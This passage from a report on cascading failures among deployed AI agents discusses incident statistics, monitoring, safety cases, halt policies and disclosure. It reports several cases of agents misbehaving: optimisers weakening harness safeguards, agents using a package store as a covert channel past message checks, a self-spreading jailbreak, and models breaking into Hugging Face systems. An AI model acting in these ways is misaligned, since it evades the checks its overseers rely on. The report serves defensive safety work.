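The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents from news articles. Its total rose from about 17,629 in mid-September to about 18,935 in mid-November 2026, or roughly 23 a day. The AI Incident Database added fewer than two a day over the summer. The rates differ partly because the monitor also counts hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not. For example, the OECD's *OpenAI Warns of High Cybersecurity Risks from Next-Gen AI Models* (2025) classifies a company's warning about its future models as a hazard.

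The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more attention. The trend therefore depends on whether one uses the total or the share. Neither is a failure rate, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much work AI does.

Companies' internal records contain far more incidents than public records do. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites an Axios report that companies were investigating tens of thousands of incidents involving agents, most of them not known to have caused real-world harm. If companies published even a small share of these, the public count could jump without any change in the agents' behaviour.

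Companies also know how much their agents are used. The newsletter AINews reported that OpenAI's monitoring system had reviewed tens of millions of runs by the company's internal coding agents. Each of the most common kinds of misbehaviour appeared in less than 1% of the traffic. But 1% of ten million runs is 100,000, so a low rate can still mean a large count. Outsiders need both the rate and the count to interpret either one.

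Severity is also hard to compare. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* describes a project that uses a language model to rate incidents from the AI Incident Database on 13 kinds of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. The ratings can show whether severe incidents are becoming a larger share of the collection, but not the exponent of a power law, because nobody has established whether one level is ten or a thousand times as bad as the one below. According to the project, voluntary reporting also biases the sample.

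### Tying expansion to measured margin

The most direct way to stop growth from using up margin is to let deployment grow only while enough margin remains. In the toy model of growth and repair, λ settled at 0.8 because growth raised it by 0.1 a year. If the company instead stopped expanding whenever λ reached 0.5, repairs at that level would lower λ by only 0.04 a year, so deployment could grow only 40% as fast as before. But the average cascade would shrink from 5 failures to 2, and the yearly total would fall from 50 to 20. The company could expand faster if it also added safeguards before anything failed.

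Dobson and colleagues suggested a similar limit for grids, alongside the existing limits on overheating, voltage and stability. One way to set it is to raise the load in a simulation until the average blackout size suddenly increases. They expected this method to be useful but slow, and difficult to apply to data from a real grid, so they were developing methods to estimate λ.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, propose rules for AI that could serve the same purpose. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. Approval would expire after a fixed period, and the developer would then have to make the case again. Auditors would withdraw approval earlier if new evidence undermined the argument. A developer could show a margin of safety by testing a model on easier versions of a dangerous task and finding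 that it managed only the easiest.

The evidence for a limit on λ comes from models of grids, and the limit's success would depend on measuring λ well. With an error of 0.14, a company would have to stop expanding when its estimate reached 0.36 to be about 84% sure that the true value was below 0.5. Safety cases can also omit a danger that nobody thought of, so Clymer and colleagues want outside experts to write an opposing "risk case", an idea that came from the inquiry into the crash of a British military aircraft.

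### Limiting how far an error can travel

A company can also lower λ directly by making it harder for one failure to cause the next. Dobson and Carreras found that this works best early in a cascade. They estimated that halving λ at the first stage would halve the average number of further outages, while halving it only at the third stage would reduce that number by about a sixth. For AI agents, this is a reason to check an agent's output before any other agent reads it.

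The best direct evidence for AI comes from Xie and colleagues, who tested a message-checking program. It greatly slowed the spread of false claims but had to process much more text. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends controlling actions as well as messages. A model would propose an action, and a separate system would decide whether to allow it. Low-risk actions could go ahead automatically, medium-risk ones would need a person's confirmation, and high-risk ones would need independent verification. If the system could not tell where an instruction came from, it would block the action.

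These controls slow down ordinary work, and people may approve requests without reading them if there are too many. They also cover only the connections that engineers know about. The agents that used a shared store of software packages as a message board would have bypassed a check on the channel intended for their messages.

An agent's memory is another connection that is easy to overlook. An agent can save a false claim during one task and treat it as established knowledge weeks later, so engineers would need to check what agents store as well as what they send.

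### Repairing after near misses

When safeguards stop most small failures, making repairs after near misses can keep margin from shrinking. This practice probably contributed to aviation's safety record.

AI companies are well placed to find near misses. AINews reported that OpenAI's monitor flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes and caught every incident that staff had reported, along with others they had missed. Investigating near misses takes more work than finding them. If a company had 30,000 episodes to examine and each took an hour, 15 engineers would need a year to get through them.

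A company might make one narrow fix for each episode, but this barely helped in the toy model. Grouping similar episodes and fixing their shared cause would probably achieve more for the same effort.

Late discovery weakens this measure. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI rated two incidents as critical but did not discover or disclose them until months later. If deployment grows quickly, λ can rise well above its balance point during such a delay, before repairs begin to lower it.

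### Protecting safeguards from optimisation

So and colleagues tested two ways to stop agents that rewrite their own harness from losing safeguards.

The simpler way is to freeze the safety text and let the optimiser change everything else. In four runs where a language model freely rewrote the rest of the harness, every harness kept its safeguards. The agents completed more ordinary tasks than in any other free-rewriting runs, and even the weaker Qwen3-30B caused harm in only 1.9% of runs. In the environment where safeguards used up the agent's limited steps, the researchers froze only the most important safeguard. All six harnesses stayed protected, and task success fell by 5 percentage points.

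Freezing works only if developers know which text matters for safety. In one run, the optimiser left the frozen rules unchanged but added a tip elsewhere that discouraged extra account checks.

The other way is to accept a rewrite only if the agent stays safe when any single safeguard is removed. Under this rule, none of the six harnesses tested in the first environment lost protection, while five of six did under the simplest gate. With Qwen3-30B, the final harnesses misused login details in 4% of runs, compared with 21% under a rule that did a similar amount of testing on the whole harness but never removed a safeguard.

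The removal rule needed 30 extra runs for each safeguard. It did not lower task success in the first environment, but lowered it by 35 percentage points in the one with limited steps. It also failed to protect the wording of safeguards. In all three runs with free rewriting, the gate allowed the optimiser to weaken the password check.

Freezing protects the wording of known safeguards, and the removal tests show whether the agent still has a backup. Developers would have to repeat the tests after changing models, because the number of safeguards that could fail under DeepSeek before harm appeared only moderately predicted how much harm Qwen3-30B caused. The average harm after removing one random safeguard was a better predictor, but measuring it took many more runs.

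### Releasing fixes in stages

Engineers can limit the damage from a faulty fix by giving it to a few agents first. If an update reaches 5% of agents before the rest, a flaw that appears immediately can affect only that 5%.

A rare flaw takes longer to appear. Suppose it breaks one task in 10,000 and the trial group completes 1,000 tasks a day. The chance of seeing the flaw is about 10% after one day and 95% after 30 days. During that month, the other agents keep the problem the update was supposed to fix. For an urgent security flaw, the delay could be worse than the risk of a bad update.

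Some flaws would go unnoticed in any trial of reasonable length. The defect behind Microsoft's November outage was live worldwide for more than three months before it caused trouble. Engineers might have found it by testing the update under heavy load on the newer machines. They could also keep a tested way to return to the old version, although this becomes less useful once other software depends on the update.

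### Avoiding dependence on one model

Using several models reduces the number of agents that one flaw can disable. If two models each fail on 1% of days and share no flaws, both fail on about one day in 10,000. If half of each model's failures come from a flaw they share, both fail on about one day in 200. Models that learned from similar data, or from each other's outputs, may share flaws and therefore give less protection than independent models would.

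Diversity among models can also lower λ. Clymer and colleagues discuss a jailbreak (an input that makes a model ignore its safeguards) that also instructs the model to pass it on to other agents. Such a jailbreak would spread less easily among models with different weaknesses. Developers could also restrict communication between agents and quarantine those that misbehave, but quarantine would work poorly against a jailbreak that had no visible effect until it had reached many agents.

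A company that uses more than one model has to test and fix each one separately. If it keeps a cheap second model as a backup without testing it properly, it could become less safe when it switches.

### Deciding in advance when to halt

A response policy is a developer's plan for reacting when its AI systems try to cause serious harm and fail. Clymer and colleagues consider a strict version, in which the developer withdraws all its AI systems after one clear and competent attempt at a catastrophe and redeploys them only after getting its safety case approved again.

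Under this policy, a catastrophe happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If the attempts are independent and continue until one of these happens, the probability of catastrophe is

$$\frac{P(\text{succeeds})}{P(\text{succeeds})+P(\text{caught})}$$

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and a 19% chance of being caught, and otherwise fails unnoticed. Under the policy, the risk that an attempt succeeds before one is caught is 1/20, or 5%. If the developer instead ignored failed attempts and changed nothing, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 63%. The policy depends heavily on detection, because if the chance of catching an attempt fell from 19% to 4%, the risk under the policy would rise from 5% to 20%.

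Halting also interrupts the loop of growth and repair, because deployment stops growing until engineers have made repairs. But it doesn't help when margin shrinks during a quiet period, so it cannot replace the removal tests.

Clymer and colleagues describe several ways the policy could fail. An AI system might learn from unnoticed attempts and do better next time. Many systems might act at once, before the developer could respond to the first. Shutting down could be disastrous if hospitals or power grids depended on the systems. A developer could reduce that last danger by keeping manual backups or withdrawing only some systems, but a partial halt would leave some agents running with the same flaw.

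A halt also needs a clear trigger. After OpenAI's models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Fortune (2026) asked whether the models had met the "critical" standard in OpenAI's risk policy. One expert thought that, on a plain reading, they had. But the standard refers to finding previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels", and people could disagree about whether the models had done that. OpenAI did not answer the question directly and promised a technical report after its review.

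Companies do sometimes pause training. Parekh (2026), in *Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, reported in September that OpenAI had done so with its most capable models for the second time since July. But pausing training does not withdraw the models already in use, and a pause that managers choose after an incident gives less assurance than a rule they adopted beforehand, because by then they know how much the halt will cost.

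### What companies commit to report

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes procedures for detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. OpenAI has also signed the European Union's code of practice, which sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm. But The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that an incident in which AI agents filled a German wiki did not clearly fit either category. OpenAI's leadership reportedly knew about the incident for weeks without disclosing it.

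On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary plan for disclosing unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models, with six reports covering the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that OpenAI was also introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues. That process could bring more near misses to light. It would also increase the number of known incidents, even if the models stayed the same.

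Governments have not settled what should happen after an AI incident is reported. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no working criteria for deciding when an incident needs international coordination, and proposed a common set. Countries could use these criteria to decide when to escalate while responding under their own laws.

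To estimate λ, outsiders would need faster reporting and more detail about each failure: when it happened, any earlier failure that led to it, and whether the agents involved shared a model or an update. They would also need to know how many tasks the company's agents had carried out. A company could publish this information as quarterly totals without revealing customers' data. Outside auditors would still need a sample of the logs to check how many links between failures the company had missed.
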